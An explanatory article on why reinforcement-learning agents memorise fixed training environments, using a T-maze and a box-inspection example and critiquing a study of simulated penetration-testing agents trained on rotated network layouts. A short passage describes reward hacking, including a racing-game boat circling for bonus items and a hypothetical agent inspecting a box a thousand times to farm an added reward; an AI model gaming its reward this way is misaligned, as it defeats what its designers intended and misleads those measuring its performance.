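# Why reinforcement-learning agents memorise a fixed training environment, and what rotating its layouts changes

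## What an agent learns when its environment never changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent gets only a score that depends on what it did, whereas a program in supervised learning studies examples with the right answers attached. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play video games, steer simulated robots, probe computer networks for weaknesses and carry out tasks with a language model. Almost all of this research takes place in simulators, which run fast and are easy to restart.

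A simulator can restart in exactly the same way every time. An agent that trains for millions of steps in one unchanging environment may learn a sequence of moves that works only there. This is called overfitting, where an agent learns details of its training environment that don't carry over to others. A common remedy is to vary the environment during training, for instance by switching between several layouts. Whether that works, and how many layouts it takes, depends on what the agent can observe and which behaviour is rewarded.

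### A maze with seven squares

Suppose an agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze. Two steps north bring it to a junction, where one arm runs two squares west and the other two squares east. The exit is at the end of one arm, and an arrow painted on the junction floor points towards it. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It earns a reward of 1 for entering the exit and 0 for everything else.

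Training runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation (here, the walls around its own square, plus the arrow if it stands on the junction) and picks an action, and the simulator returns a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one run of the task. In this maze, an episode ends at the exit or after ten moves, and the simulator then puts the agent back at the foot of the T.

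The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a discount factor below 1 generally encourages the agent to reach its goal sooner. If the exit is in the west and $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route (north, north, west, west) earns the reward on the fourth move, for a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. An agent that wastes two moves gets $0.9^5$, about 0.59.

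The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, a list of five things:

$$M = (S, A, R, T, p)$$

$S$ is the set of states (the seven squares), $A$ the set of actions (the four moves) and $R$ the reward function. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $p(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The T-maze is deterministic, meaning that each action in a given state has exactly one possible result, and the start never varies. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$.

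The agent does not see the whole maze, though. On the first square of the west arm, it sees a wall to the north and a wall to the south, and the first square of the east arm looks the same. This is called partial observability, because the agent's observations do not reveal everything that matters for its choice. The formal model, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), adds a set of possible observations and a function that produces an observation from each state. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a larger experiment that was also partially observable, in which the agent had to cross random mazes up to 25 cells wide while seeing only the 9×9 patch around itself.

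Under partial observability, a policy may need memory. If the exit is sometimes west and sometimes east, an agent one step into an arm has to remember which way the arrow pointed, because the walls don't show where the exit is. Its policy must therefore depend on the history of observations and actions. Agents usually do this with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. Murphy cautions that such networks often cope well with hidden information but typically do not plan information-gathering actions, such as scanning or inspecting, whose only benefit is what the agent learns from them.

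### Adding the layout to the mathematics

So far the T-maze has had one layout. To describe several at once, researchers use a contextual Markov decision process, in which a context $c$ stands for the layout. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split each state into two parts, $(s', c)$: the situation inside the maze and the maze itself. A distribution $p(c)$ governs which layout comes up at the start of an episode. The layout then stays put until the episode ends, which in symbols is the condition

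$$T\big((s_2', c_2) \mid (s_1', c_1), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c_2 \neq c_1.$$

In the T-maze, $c$ is either "exit west" or "exit east". In a video game, it might be the number the program uses to generate a level. It can also be a physical property. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) treat gravity and friction as contexts and hide them, so the agent has to infer them from the effects of its own actions. The T-maze's context is only partly hidden, since the agent can't see it at the foot of the maze but can at the junction.

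An unchanging environment is then the special case in which $p(c)$ puts all its weight on a single layout. Rotation switches between layouts during training, on a schedule or at random, and so spreads the weight out. Robotics researchers have a version of this called domain randomisation. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which the simulator picks one of the training environments uniformly at random for each episode.

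### Two policies with the same return

We can compare two policies when the exit is always in the west. The first is the list of moves "north, north, west, west". The second is "go north to the junction, read the arrow, and keep going the way it points".

The list is an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions carried out without regard to observations. The second is a closed-loop policy, whose actions depend on what the agent observes. Both take the same four moves and earn 0.729, though anyone who wanted an agent that can find its way out of mazes would prefer the second.

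This is no accident of the T-maze. Take any deterministic environment with a fixed start, and any closed-loop policy that makes no random choices. The first observation is the same in every episode, so the first action is too. That action has only one possible result, so the second observation is always the same, hence also the second action, and so on to the end. The closed-loop policy therefore produces one particular sequence of actions, and an open-loop policy that plays back this sequence earns exactly the same return. Random choices don't help either: a policy that sometimes picks at random amounts to a mixture of fixed sequences, and a mixture cannot beat its best member. So the best achievable return is the same with eyes open or shut, and no amount of extra training on that layout will make the reward favour the agent that looks. (If looking took a move of its own, the reward would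 favour the agent that doesn't.)

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built training algorithms around this fact. Their methods learn a fixed action sequence rather than a policy in the usual sense. This is a much smaller problem, because they need only one action for each time step, while a closed-loop method must find one for each state. A simulated pendulum can swing itself upright without feedback if nothing disturbs it. More surprisingly, their method did about as well as soft actor-critic, a standard closed-loop algorithm, on two simulated walking robots whose starting position varied randomly between episodes. A fixed sequence worked there because the variation was small enough and the robots were stable enough, but Eberhard and colleagues say that no ordinary fixed sequence will keep a pendulum balanced upright or play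 Go.

The two kinds of policy behave differently when the same action sequence can have several outcomes. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) illustrates this with a short route where an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. An open-loop planner has to score "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" as separate plans, each of which may fail, while a closed-loop planner can score "enter, then take whichever is open".

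If the T-maze's exit is west in half the episodes and east in the other half, an agent that reads the arrow still earns 0.729 every time. The best fixed sequence tries one arm and then the other: north, north, west, west, then east four times. It finds a western exit on the fourth move and an eastern one on the eighth, for an average of $(0.9^3 + 0.9^7)/2$, or about 0.604. With rotation, an agent that ignores the arrow therefore earns less than one that reads it, but the gap is smaller than might be expected because the agent still gets out every time, only more slowly.

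### What training pushes towards

Two families of algorithm recur in work on this problem.

Value-based methods learn $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and choose the action with the highest value. The simplest form of Q-learning keeps these values in a table and moves each one towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. DQN (deep Q-network) replaces the table with a neural network.

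Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to higher returns more likely. Actor-critic methods also learn a second function, the critic, which estimates the expected return and so makes the adjustments less noisy. A3C is an actor-critic method that trains on many copies of the environment in parallel, and *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) applied it to three-dimensional mazes. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far the policy can shift in one update.

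None of these algorithms is open-loop by construction. The network receives observations at every step, and what it learns in a fixed maze is rarely a literal list of moves. The more likely result is a policy that responds to some observations and disregards the ones that would matter elsewhere: "at the junction, go west", whatever the arrow shows. *Connect the Dots* (2026) works through a stripped-down case of this, with two contexts, two actions and a single decision per episode. In its model the log-odds of choosing the first action are the sum of two terms:

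$$\underbrace{(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2)}_{\text{varies with the context } z} + \underbrace{(b_1 - b_2)}_{\text{the same in every context}}$$

If one action is right too often during training, the policy can raise its average reward through the second term, by favouring that action regardless of context. The paper proves that when the two contexts are balanced well enough, a simple policy-gradient method converges to a policy that uses the context. It also proves that imbalance produces a fixed preference and poor results on unfamiliar tasks. A single unchanging layout is the extreme case of imbalance. The arrow always points west, so "follow the arrow" and "go west" prescribe the same action throughout training.

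### Why the training score hides it

For a long time, reinforcement-learning researchers normally tested an agent in the same environment it trained in, which would count as an elementary mistake in supervised learning. Kirk and colleagues give as examples two of the field's most popular test beds, Atari games and the robot tasks of the physics simulator MuJoCo. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that Atari games are deterministic by design. A high score under this procedure could come from either of the T-maze policies.

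The fix is to keep some layouts back. A held-out layout is one that plays no part in training and serves only to test the agent. With a set $C_{\text{train}}$ of training layouts and a set $C_{\text{test}}$ of held-out ones, the generalisation gap is performance on the first minus performance on the second:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi; C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; C_{\text{test}})$$

where $J(\pi; C)$ is the average return over the layouts in $C$. Train on the western exit and hold out the eastern one. The memorised list scores 0.729 in training and 0 on the held-out layout, where it walks to the end of the wrong arm, so its gap is 0.729. The arrow-reader's gap is 0. If the two sets are identical, the gap is 0 for every policy whatsoever, which is the trouble with the older procedure in one line.

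An agent that moves at random also has a gap near 0, because it does equally badly on the training and test layouts. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging an agent first by its return on the test layouts, with the gap as a supplement.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, used random seeds in place of layouts. A seed is a number that fixes a simulator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same starting situation. They trained agents on between 1 and 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. About 10 training seeds were enough for a simple two-jointed arm that has to swing itself up, and 5 were enough for a robot arm throwing a ball into a box. With five boxes, only one of which gave a reward, the agents still overfitted with 100 seeds.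 When agents trained on a single seed of that task, the test score rose a little and then fell as training went on, a decline that the training score alone would not reveal.

Zhang and colleagues also tested for memorisation more directly by scrambling the reward in a pole-balancing task. They divided the task's possible states into bins and multiplied the reward in some bins by arbitrary factors. Agents with one training seed learned the arbitrary rewards. Agents with 100 seeds could not memorise them all and mostly learned the real task, until the scrambling left no real task to learn. Variety seems to have worked here by making memorisation too difficult, but how much variety is needed depends on the task. In the random mazes with the 9×9 view, a sizeable gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 20,000 mazes.

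The choice of held-out layouts also matters, because a new seed may change very little. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents can overfit to map layouts, traffic patterns and even simulator bugs. For agents that control networks, it advises holding out whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of high load, as well as seeds.

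## Why skipping the look around can earn more reward

In the T-maze, reading the arrow took no extra action, so agents earned the same reward whether they read it or ignored it. Often, though, looking takes a separate action. An invented example with round numbers shows how that affects reward.

Suppose a prize worth 100 lies in one of four closed boxes. Inspecting a box subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and reveals whether the prize is inside. Opening a box subtracts 3 and wins the prize if it is there. An episode ends when the agent wins the prize or has opened boxes ten times. Later rewards count in full, so the return is 100 if the agent wins the prize, minus the total penalties. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Becker, Reti and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that were trained in a simulated computer network with similar penalties and gave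 up scanning.

If the prize is now in box 1 in every episode, an agent earns 97 by opening box 1 straight away and 96 by inspecting it first. The inspection reduces the reward by 1 and only reveals what was also true in every earlier episode.

### How training removes the inspection

In Q-learning, opening box 1 at the start has a value of 97. Inspecting it has a value of 96, because the agent receives a reward of −1 and can still earn 97 afterwards. Once the agent's estimates are accurate enough to show this difference, it inspects only when it tries an action at random.

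A policy-gradient method gets there gradually. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent inspects box 1 before opening it, so that the expected return is $J = 97 - p$. If the policy sets $p$ through its log-odds $\theta$, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = -p(1-p),$$

which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and 1. On average, each update therefore makes inspection rarer. The updates shrink as $p$ approaches 0, so inspection dwindles rather than stopping at once. A cheaper inspection would only slow this down: at a cost of 0.01 the slope is a hundred times gentler, but it still points the same way.

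### When the prize moves

If the simulator puts the prize in a random box at the start of each episode, the ranking of the policies changes. The table gives the return of three policies for each prize position.

| Policy | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep opening box 1 | 97 | −30 | −30 | −30 | 1.75 |
| Open the boxes in order | 97 | 94 | 91 | 88 | 92.5 |
| Inspect until the place is known, then open | 96 | 95 | 94 | 94 | 94.75 |

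The inspecting agent looks into boxes 1, 2 and 3 in turn and stops when it finds the prize. If all three are empty, the prize must be in box 4, so the agent opens that box without looking. In three episodes out of four, the memorising agent opens an empty box ten times, because it learned in training to open box 1 and never learned what to do when box 1 is empty.

The column for box 1 is the fixed layout again, where the inspecting agent comes last and the other two tie.

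Rotating the layouts stops the memorised policy from working but, as in the T-maze, an open-loop policy still always succeeds. That policy opens the boxes in order, and an agent that inspects earns only 2.25 more on average.

### When an inspection is worth its cost

Suppose $n$ boxes could still hold the prize, all equally likely, and that inspecting costs $c$ and opening costs $k$. The agent can open one of them at once, for $k$. Or it can inspect that box and open it only if the prize is inside, which happens one time in $n$, for an expected cost of $c + k/n$. Either way it ends up with the prize or with the same $n-1$ boxes left, so everything that comes later cancels out. Inspecting pays when $c + k/n < k$, or

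$$c < k\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With an opening penalty of 3, an inspection is worth up to 2.25 when four boxes remain, 2 when three remain and 1.5 when two remain. If each inspection carries a penalty of 1, the net savings are 1.25, 1 and 0.5. The agent always starts with four boxes, reaches three in three-quarters of episodes and reaches two in half of them, so the average saving per episode is $1.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 2.25$. This is the difference between the last two averages in the table. With an inspection penalty of 1.8, the best agent would inspect at most two boxes and then open the other two without inspecting them. With a penalty above 2.25, it would never inspect, however often the prize moved.

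For a memorised layout, $n = 1$ and the right-hand side is zero, so inspecting isn't worthwhile if it loses the agent any reward. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so raising the prize to 1,000 would not make the agent start inspecting again.

The boxes need not be equally likely to hold the prize. If a box holds it with probability $q$, inspecting that box before opening it earns more reward on average when $c < k(1-q)$. With $c = 1$ and $k = 3$, this means $q$ must be below two-thirds. If the simulator moves the prize but leaves it in box 1 in 80% of episodes, the best policy still opens box 1 without inspecting it and starts looking only if that box is empty. The agent can therefore keep skipping the first look when the rotation favours one layout.

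In decision analysis, the value of information, as *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes it, is the benefit of learning how an uncertainty turns out before choosing. When the prize is placed at random, an agent that cannot inspect earns 92.5 on average and would earn 97 if someone told it the right box, so the information is worth 4.5. When the prize is always in the same box, the agent earns 97 whether or not it is told, so the information is worth nothing.

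Similar box problems appear in economics and in planning. In Weitzman's Pandora's box problem of 1979, each box holds an independent random value, and the searcher must pay to see it before taking the box. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) studies a variant where the searcher may also take a box unseen. The best plan can be complicated, because the value in one box may change the order in which to inspect two others. Still, there is an optimal plan in which only one particular box may be taken unseen, much as the inspecting agent takes box 4 unseen.

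Looking can also give wrong answers. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduced the tiger problem, a classic example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The agent may listen before it opens a door, but listening is "neither free nor entirely accurate" (*Tiger*, an online description of the problem). An agent that trained with the tiger always behind the left door would have no reason to listen.

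### Two training layouts

Suppose the designer does rotate the prize, but only between boxes 1 and 2. Inspection is better under the rule with $n = 2$, since 1 is less than 1.5. The best policy inspects box 1, opens it if the prize is there and otherwise opens box 2. It earns 96 every time, while opening the two boxes in order earns 95.5 on average.

This agent looks before it acts and chooses based on what it sees, but it has learned only to tell two familiar layouts apart. When the prize is in box 3, it finds box 1 empty, then opens box 2 and finds that empty too, which never happened in training. If it keeps opening box 2 until it has used all ten tries, it earns −31.

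The agent that trained on all four positions makes the same kind of inference about box 4, and it is right because there is no fifth box. If it waited to see the prize before opening a box, its average reward would fall to 94.5. Training rewards an agent for assuming it has met every possible layout, even when it hasn't.

In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the two abilities environment recognition and environment learning. A recogniser uses its observations to pick one of the environments it remembers, while a learner works out the new environment directly from its observations. In their analysis, part of a recogniser's error on a new environment remains however long it observes, because even the closest environment it remembers differs from the new one.

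They tested this on world models, networks that predict what an agent will observe next. One task was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with gravity, masses and pole length varying between environments. A model trained on four of these environments predicted those four well and new ones much worse. An early version of the same model predicted the familiar environments less well but new ones clearly better, so further training had made it worse at generalising. The range of the environments mattered as well as their number. Training on 16 environments from a wide range worked about as well as training on 8,000 from a narrow one, and training on 8,000 from the wide range worked far better than either.

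Wang and colleagues trained models on either 128 or 32,000 maze layouts, keeping the total number of video frames the same. After 10,000 steps of observation, the model trained on 128 mazes scored 26.0 for image accuracy on familiar mazes and 21.5 on new ones, where higher is better. The model trained on 32,000 scored 25.1 and 24.7. These models only made predictions and never had to decide whether to give up reward to look around, so the results bear only on what a network learns from its observations.

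An earlier experiment in image classification showed the same progression. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many tasks from one set of images by randomly mixing the pixels and permuting the labels. With few tasks, their network memorised them all. With more, it used the examples it was given to identify which known task it was facing. With more still, it learned unfamiliar tasks from their examples. That last step took at least 8,192 tasks, but the number is specific to their set-up and is little guide to how many mazes or boxes an agent would need.

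### A label that gives the layout away

Suppose instead that the prize rotates through all four boxes, but the agent's first observation includes a layout number. Layout 1 always has the prize in box 3, layout 2 in box 1, and so on. The agent can learn which box goes with each number, open the right one immediately and earn 97 in every episode. That beats the inspecting agent's 94.75, so training again removes inspection, even with a full rotation. If the designer then reassigns the numbers at random, the learned table is right one time in four, and an agent that keeps using it averages 1.75.

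The label could also be a wall colour, a background picture or a machine's address. Using such a clue is sensible if it means the same thing everywhere, like the arrow in the T-maze, but it causes problems if the agent can only have memorised its meaning.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied this problem in networks that are supposed to learn each new task from a few examples. In one task, the network has to say how far an object has turned from its standard orientation, after seeing examples of that object at known angles. With few training objects, it can recognise each one from the test picture, recall its standard orientation and ignore the examples. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation by the condition

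$$I(\hat{y}^*; D \mid x^*, \theta) = 0.$$

Here $\hat{y}^*$ is the prediction, $D$ the task's examples, $x^*$ the test input and $\theta$ the network's learned parameters. The mutual information $I$ measures how much $D$ reveals about the prediction once $x^*$ and $\theta$ are known. It is zero when the network does not use the examples. In the boxes, $x^*$ corresponds to the layout number and $D$ to what an inspection would show.

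The usual remedies are to remove the identifying information or to shuffle it. Giving each episode a random layout number would make the table useless and restore the 2.25 advantage of inspecting. Yin and colleagues point out that shuffling isn't always possible, since nobody can assign prescriptions to symptoms at random to train a medical system. They instead penalise the network for storing information about particular tasks in its parameters.

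### An inspection that pays may still go unlearned

The 2.25 advantage also depends on the agent using the result of an inspection, which it hasn't learned to do early in training. An agent that inspects a box and then opens the boxes in order regardless earns 91.5 on average, 1 less than if it had not inspected. Training may therefore remove inspection before the agent learns to use the result.

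Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small grid world with four coloured buses (*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, 2020). The buses' destinations had 24 permutations, and an agent could see the current one by touching a map. Agents had a whole episode to explore, and reward from that episode did not count towards the objective. Two standard methods that trained exploring and acting jointly still earned the same return as agents that never explored. Their agents ignored the map and the buses and walked to the goal.

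The drop in looking around can also be temporary. In *MEM1* (2025), a language-model agent learning to answer questions searched less early in training, perhaps to avoid formatting mistakes, and its reward rose. Later in training, it searched more again.

### A correct reward and a poor training set

An agent that stops looking around in a fixed layout is correctly maximising the stated reward. The fault lies in the training set, where no episode requires the agent to find out where the prize is. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) develop a formal theory of how a policy can be optimal in every training layout and still do poorly in new ones.

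This differs from reward hacking, where an agent exploits an error in the reward function. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that goes round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The paper compares a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect substitute that the agent receives. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward.

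The training score is a proxy for performance in all layouts only in a loose sense. Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions within one environment, with the same distribution of starting states. In the boxes, the reward function stays the same and only the prize's starting position changes. That reward function ranks the policies sensibly as soon as the prize moves.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A designer who noticed the missing inspections might leave the prize in box 1 and add a reward of 2 for each inspection. Each inspection would then bring a net gain of 1, and an agent that inspected box 1 a thousand times before opening it would earn 1,097. Moving the prize around would not fix this, because the agent would get the same reward for those thousand inspections wherever the prize was.

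## A simulated network with 24 orders of its machines

Penetration testers attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Skilled testers are scarce, so several research groups have tried to train agents for the job in simulators. Becker and colleagues, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the European Space Agency, ran small early tests in which agents trained on a single simulated network memorised it and skipped scanning. They give no figures for those tests. Most of their paper is about the remedy, reordering the machines during training.

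### The network and its rewards

Schwartz built the original simulator for an honours thesis, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and showed that Q-learning could find the best route through small networks. The agent can scan a machine to learn what software it runs or attempt to gain access. Each kind of attempt works only against particular software, so the agent can use a scan to choose which one to make.

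In the version by Becker and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of −1 for a scan, −3 for an attempt and +100 for a machine it fully gains. It must first take over an entry machine, which brings rewards of −1 and +50. With these rewards, by the break-even rule from the box example, scanning first is better when an attempt is less than two-thirds likely to work.

In Schwartz's simulator, an attempt against the right software succeeded with some probability. Becker and colleagues made each attempt either always work or always fail, which is closer to how real attempts behave. This also makes the network fully deterministic, so a single unchanging network has the same weakness as the T-maze.

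There are three scenarios. Scenario A has four machines, three of which the agent can gain. B has two machines and the agent can gain one. C also has two, and the agent can gain both. Becker and colleagues added two empty machines to B and C, so that every network had four machines besides the entry machine. The most an agent can earn before costs is therefore 350 in A, 150 in B and 250 in C. (The paper's text has the figures for B and C the other way round, which fits neither its descriptions of the scenarios nor its table of results.)

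### Reordering the machines

Four machines can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders. In a real network, changing the order would mean swapping IP addresses, and a human tester would hardly notice. For the agent it is a large change, because the simulator represents the network as a grid of numbers with a row for each machine, and every action refers to a machine by its position, such as "scan machine 3". Becker and colleagues found that an agent trained on one order could not solve another.

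They therefore rotated the orders during training, switching to a new one whenever the agent had gained every available machine or used 100 steps. Q-learning went through the orders in a fixed sequence, while A3C trained on all of them in parallel. The entry machine stayed in the same position throughout.

*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) had already extended the same simulator so that it shuffles the machine and subnetwork numbers before each episode, to stop agents from memorising addresses.

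### DQN and the problem of interference

DQN learned to solve a single order of scenario A, but when it trained on two orders, it could not solve either. Becker and colleagues tried 384 combinations of settings, trained the best 16 agents for ten times as long, and switched to a second implementation in case the first had a bug. The reward fell during training and nearly always settled around −100.

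They suspect that each change of order undid what the neural network had learned from the previous order, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents practised perpendicular parking in simulation for 500,000 steps and then moved on to diagonal parking. Two of the algorithms, PPO and Drama, got better at the new task but rapidly lost the old one. Something similar can happen within a single unchanging game. In most of the games in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (2020), training on one segment sharply increased the network's prediction errors in other segments.

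Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, distinguish forgetting from interference, where two tasks require different actions for the same observation. They illustrate interference with pictures that each contain two handwritten digits. A network with a single output layer learned to name the top-left digit and then the bottom-right one, but lost almost all its skill at the first task, even with standard protections against forgetting. It kept both skills when given a separate output layer for each task.

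A common protection, the replay buffer, also fails when there is interference. The buffer stores past experience, from which DQN draws its training examples at random. Kessler and colleagues point out that if two tasks look alike, the buffer holds the same state and action with different rewards. The two network orders look alike until the agent has scanned something, so there is some interference here.

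Neither explanation fits the DQN result well. The smallest replay buffer in the search held 1,000 steps, or at least ten episodes. Since the order changed at least every 100 steps, the network would have trained on a mixture of both orders rather than on long blocks of one order at a time like those in the parking experiment. Interference should not have driven the reward down to −100 either. An attempt that works in one of two orders still earns $0.5 \times 100 - 3 = 47$ on average, so an agent that confuses the orders should keep making attempts.

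An agent scores −100 if it spends all 100 steps on the actions with the smallest penalty and gains nothing. Such an agent has failed to take even the entry machine, although that step is the same in both orders. The failure therefore looks more like a general breakdown of training than a conflict between two layouts. DQN also trained for far fewer steps than the other algorithms, at most 1 million against 8 million, although more steps did not seem to be helping.

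### From 24 orders to 72

Becker and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of settings for each of two algorithms, Q-learning and A3C, and picked each algorithm's best agent for each scenario. An agent solves an order if it gains every machine that can be gained. The best Q-learning agents solved all 24 orders in scenario A, 14 in B and 16 in C. The best A3C agents solved all 24 in each scenario.

Q-learning stores its values in a table, so an update for one situation neither disrupts nor improves what it has learned about the others. On scenario A, it needed about 7 million steps before it could solve every order of the machines.

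In the second stage, each A3C agent had to learn all three scenarios, 72 orders in total. After 8 million steps, none of the 1,296 agents came close to the earlier results. Becker and colleagues then trained the 12 best for 200 million steps, and one of them solved all 72 orders. They report no results between 8 million and 200 million steps, so that agent may have needed far fewer than 200 million.

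The table compares these agents with Penbox, an existing program that works through a fixed decision tree. The first three columns of figures come from the paper, and the last two follow from them. If an agent takes $x$ actions that cost 1 and $y$ that cost 3, then

$$x + y = \text{actions}, \qquad x + 3y = \text{maximum before costs} - \text{reward}.$$

| Scenario and agent | Orders solved | Average reward | Average actions | Actions costing 1 | Actions costing 3 |
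|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, decision tree | 24 | 317.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| A, Q-learning | 24 | 327.1 | 12.4 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| A, A3C trained on A | 24 | 301.9 | 17.4 | 2.0 | 15.4 |
| A, A3C trained on all 72 | 24 | 304.4 | 22.3 | 10.7 | 11.6 |
| B, decision tree | 24 | 107.5 | 21.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| B, Q-learning | 14 | 135.9 | 11.0 | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| B, A3C trained on B | 24 | 136.8 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
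| B, A3C trained on all 72 | 24 | 129.7 | 11.6 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| C, decision tree | 24 | 201.5 | 23.5 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| C, Q-learning | 16 | 232.5 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| C, A3C trained on C | 24 | 223.3 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| C, A3C trained on all 72 | 24 | 208.5 | 21.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

The Q-learning averages for B and C leave out the orders it failed to solve, which flatters it.

Becker and colleagues conclude that A3C took fewer actions than the decision tree in most cases. This holds for B and C but not for A, where the agent trained on that scenario took about as many actions as the tree and earned almost 16 points less, and the agent trained on all 72 orders took about five more actions than the tree. The agent trained on all 72 orders averaged about 22, 12 and 22 actions in the three scenarios, compared with the paper's stated minimums of 9, 6 and 6, although Becker and colleagues write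 that it solved everything with an optimal path.

### Did the agents start scanning again?

Becker and colleagues introduced the rotation because agents had skipped scanning, but they don't report how often the agents scanned afterwards. The second-last column of the table comes closest to a count, but it also includes the entry step and a few other actions.

On scenario A, the A3C agent took only two low-penalty actions per episode. One was the entry step, and the other was probably the scan that reveals which machines exist, because the simulator allows actions only on machines the agent has discovered. If so, the agent did not inspect individual machines, even though it had trained on all 24 orders. It gained three machines by trial and error, in about 15 attempts.

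Like opening the boxes one by one, trial and error is an open-loop policy that works for every order of the machines. In scenario A, three kinds of attempt are useful, one for each machine that the agent can gain, so trying all three on all four machines takes at most 12 attempts. With the entry step and one scan to find the machines, the total cost is at most 38 and the reward at least 312.

An agent would do better by scanning all four machines and then making three well-chosen attempts. It would need nine actions, including the entry step and the first scan, and would earn 335. Becker and colleagues give almost the same figures for the best possible result, nine actions and 334. Scanning could therefore add up to 23 points per episode once the orders rotated, but A3C did not learn to do it, and its average of 302 was lower than the blind list would have earned.

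The discount factor may be part of the reason. The search over settings chose 0.5 for this agent, so a 100-point reward loses half its value if it comes one step later. That loss is far larger than the two-point difference between a scan and an attempt, so the discount factor favours an early guess. But the Q-learning agent for scenario A had an even lower discount factor, and it took 7.2 low-penalty actions and 5.3 attempts, not far from the ideal six and three.

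The agent trained on all 72 orders took 10.7 low-penalty actions on scenario A, so it probably scanned a good deal. But it made 11.6 attempts, more than the decision tree did after a similar amount of scanning, which suggests that it made poor use of what it found. The extra orders may not be the reason for the extra scans, because this agent also trained 25 times as long with different settings and had to work out which scenario it was in.

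### Testing on orders the agent had not seen

In the first two stages, the agents faced the same orders in training and in testing, so only the third stage measured generalisation. Testing agents in their training environment is still normal in reinforcement learning, according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes another simulator for network attack and defence.

For that stage, Becker and colleagues took the best A3C settings for each scenario, trained a new agent on 12 orders and held out the other 12. If the agent could not solve all 24, they moved one order from the test set to the training set and started again. The agents solved all 24 with 20 training orders in scenario A, 12 in B and 18 in C. Since 12 was the first number they tried, fewer might have been enough in B.

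Becker and colleagues chose the settings by how well agents did on all 24 orders, including the held-out ones. They also used the test results to decide when to stop adding training orders. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends three separate sets of scenarios, so that the final test plays no part in such decisions.

Repeating the test also gave the agents more chances to pass by luck, and the test became easier each time. Scenario A took nine rounds, during which the test set shrank from 12 orders to 4. An agent with an 80% chance of solving any new order would pass a 12-order test 7% of the time and a 4-order test 41% of the time. The agent that passed with 20 training orders may therefore have been little better than the one that failed with 19.

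The training curves for scenario A were also noisy. Agents learned to solve a held-out order, then failed it after more training. With 22 training orders, Becker and colleagues saw clear overfitting after a million steps, although the final agent solved every order.

### Duplicates in the test set

In scenarios B and C, the two empty machines are identical, so swapping them changes nothing and the 24 orders give only 12 different layouts, each appearing twice. Becker and colleagues mention this but still count 24 orders when they divide them into training and test sets.

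The paper does not describe how the orders were divided. If the division was random, the twin of a held-out order in scenario B had a 12 in 23 chance (52%) of being in the training set. In scenario C, with 18 training orders, the chance was 18 in 23 (78%).

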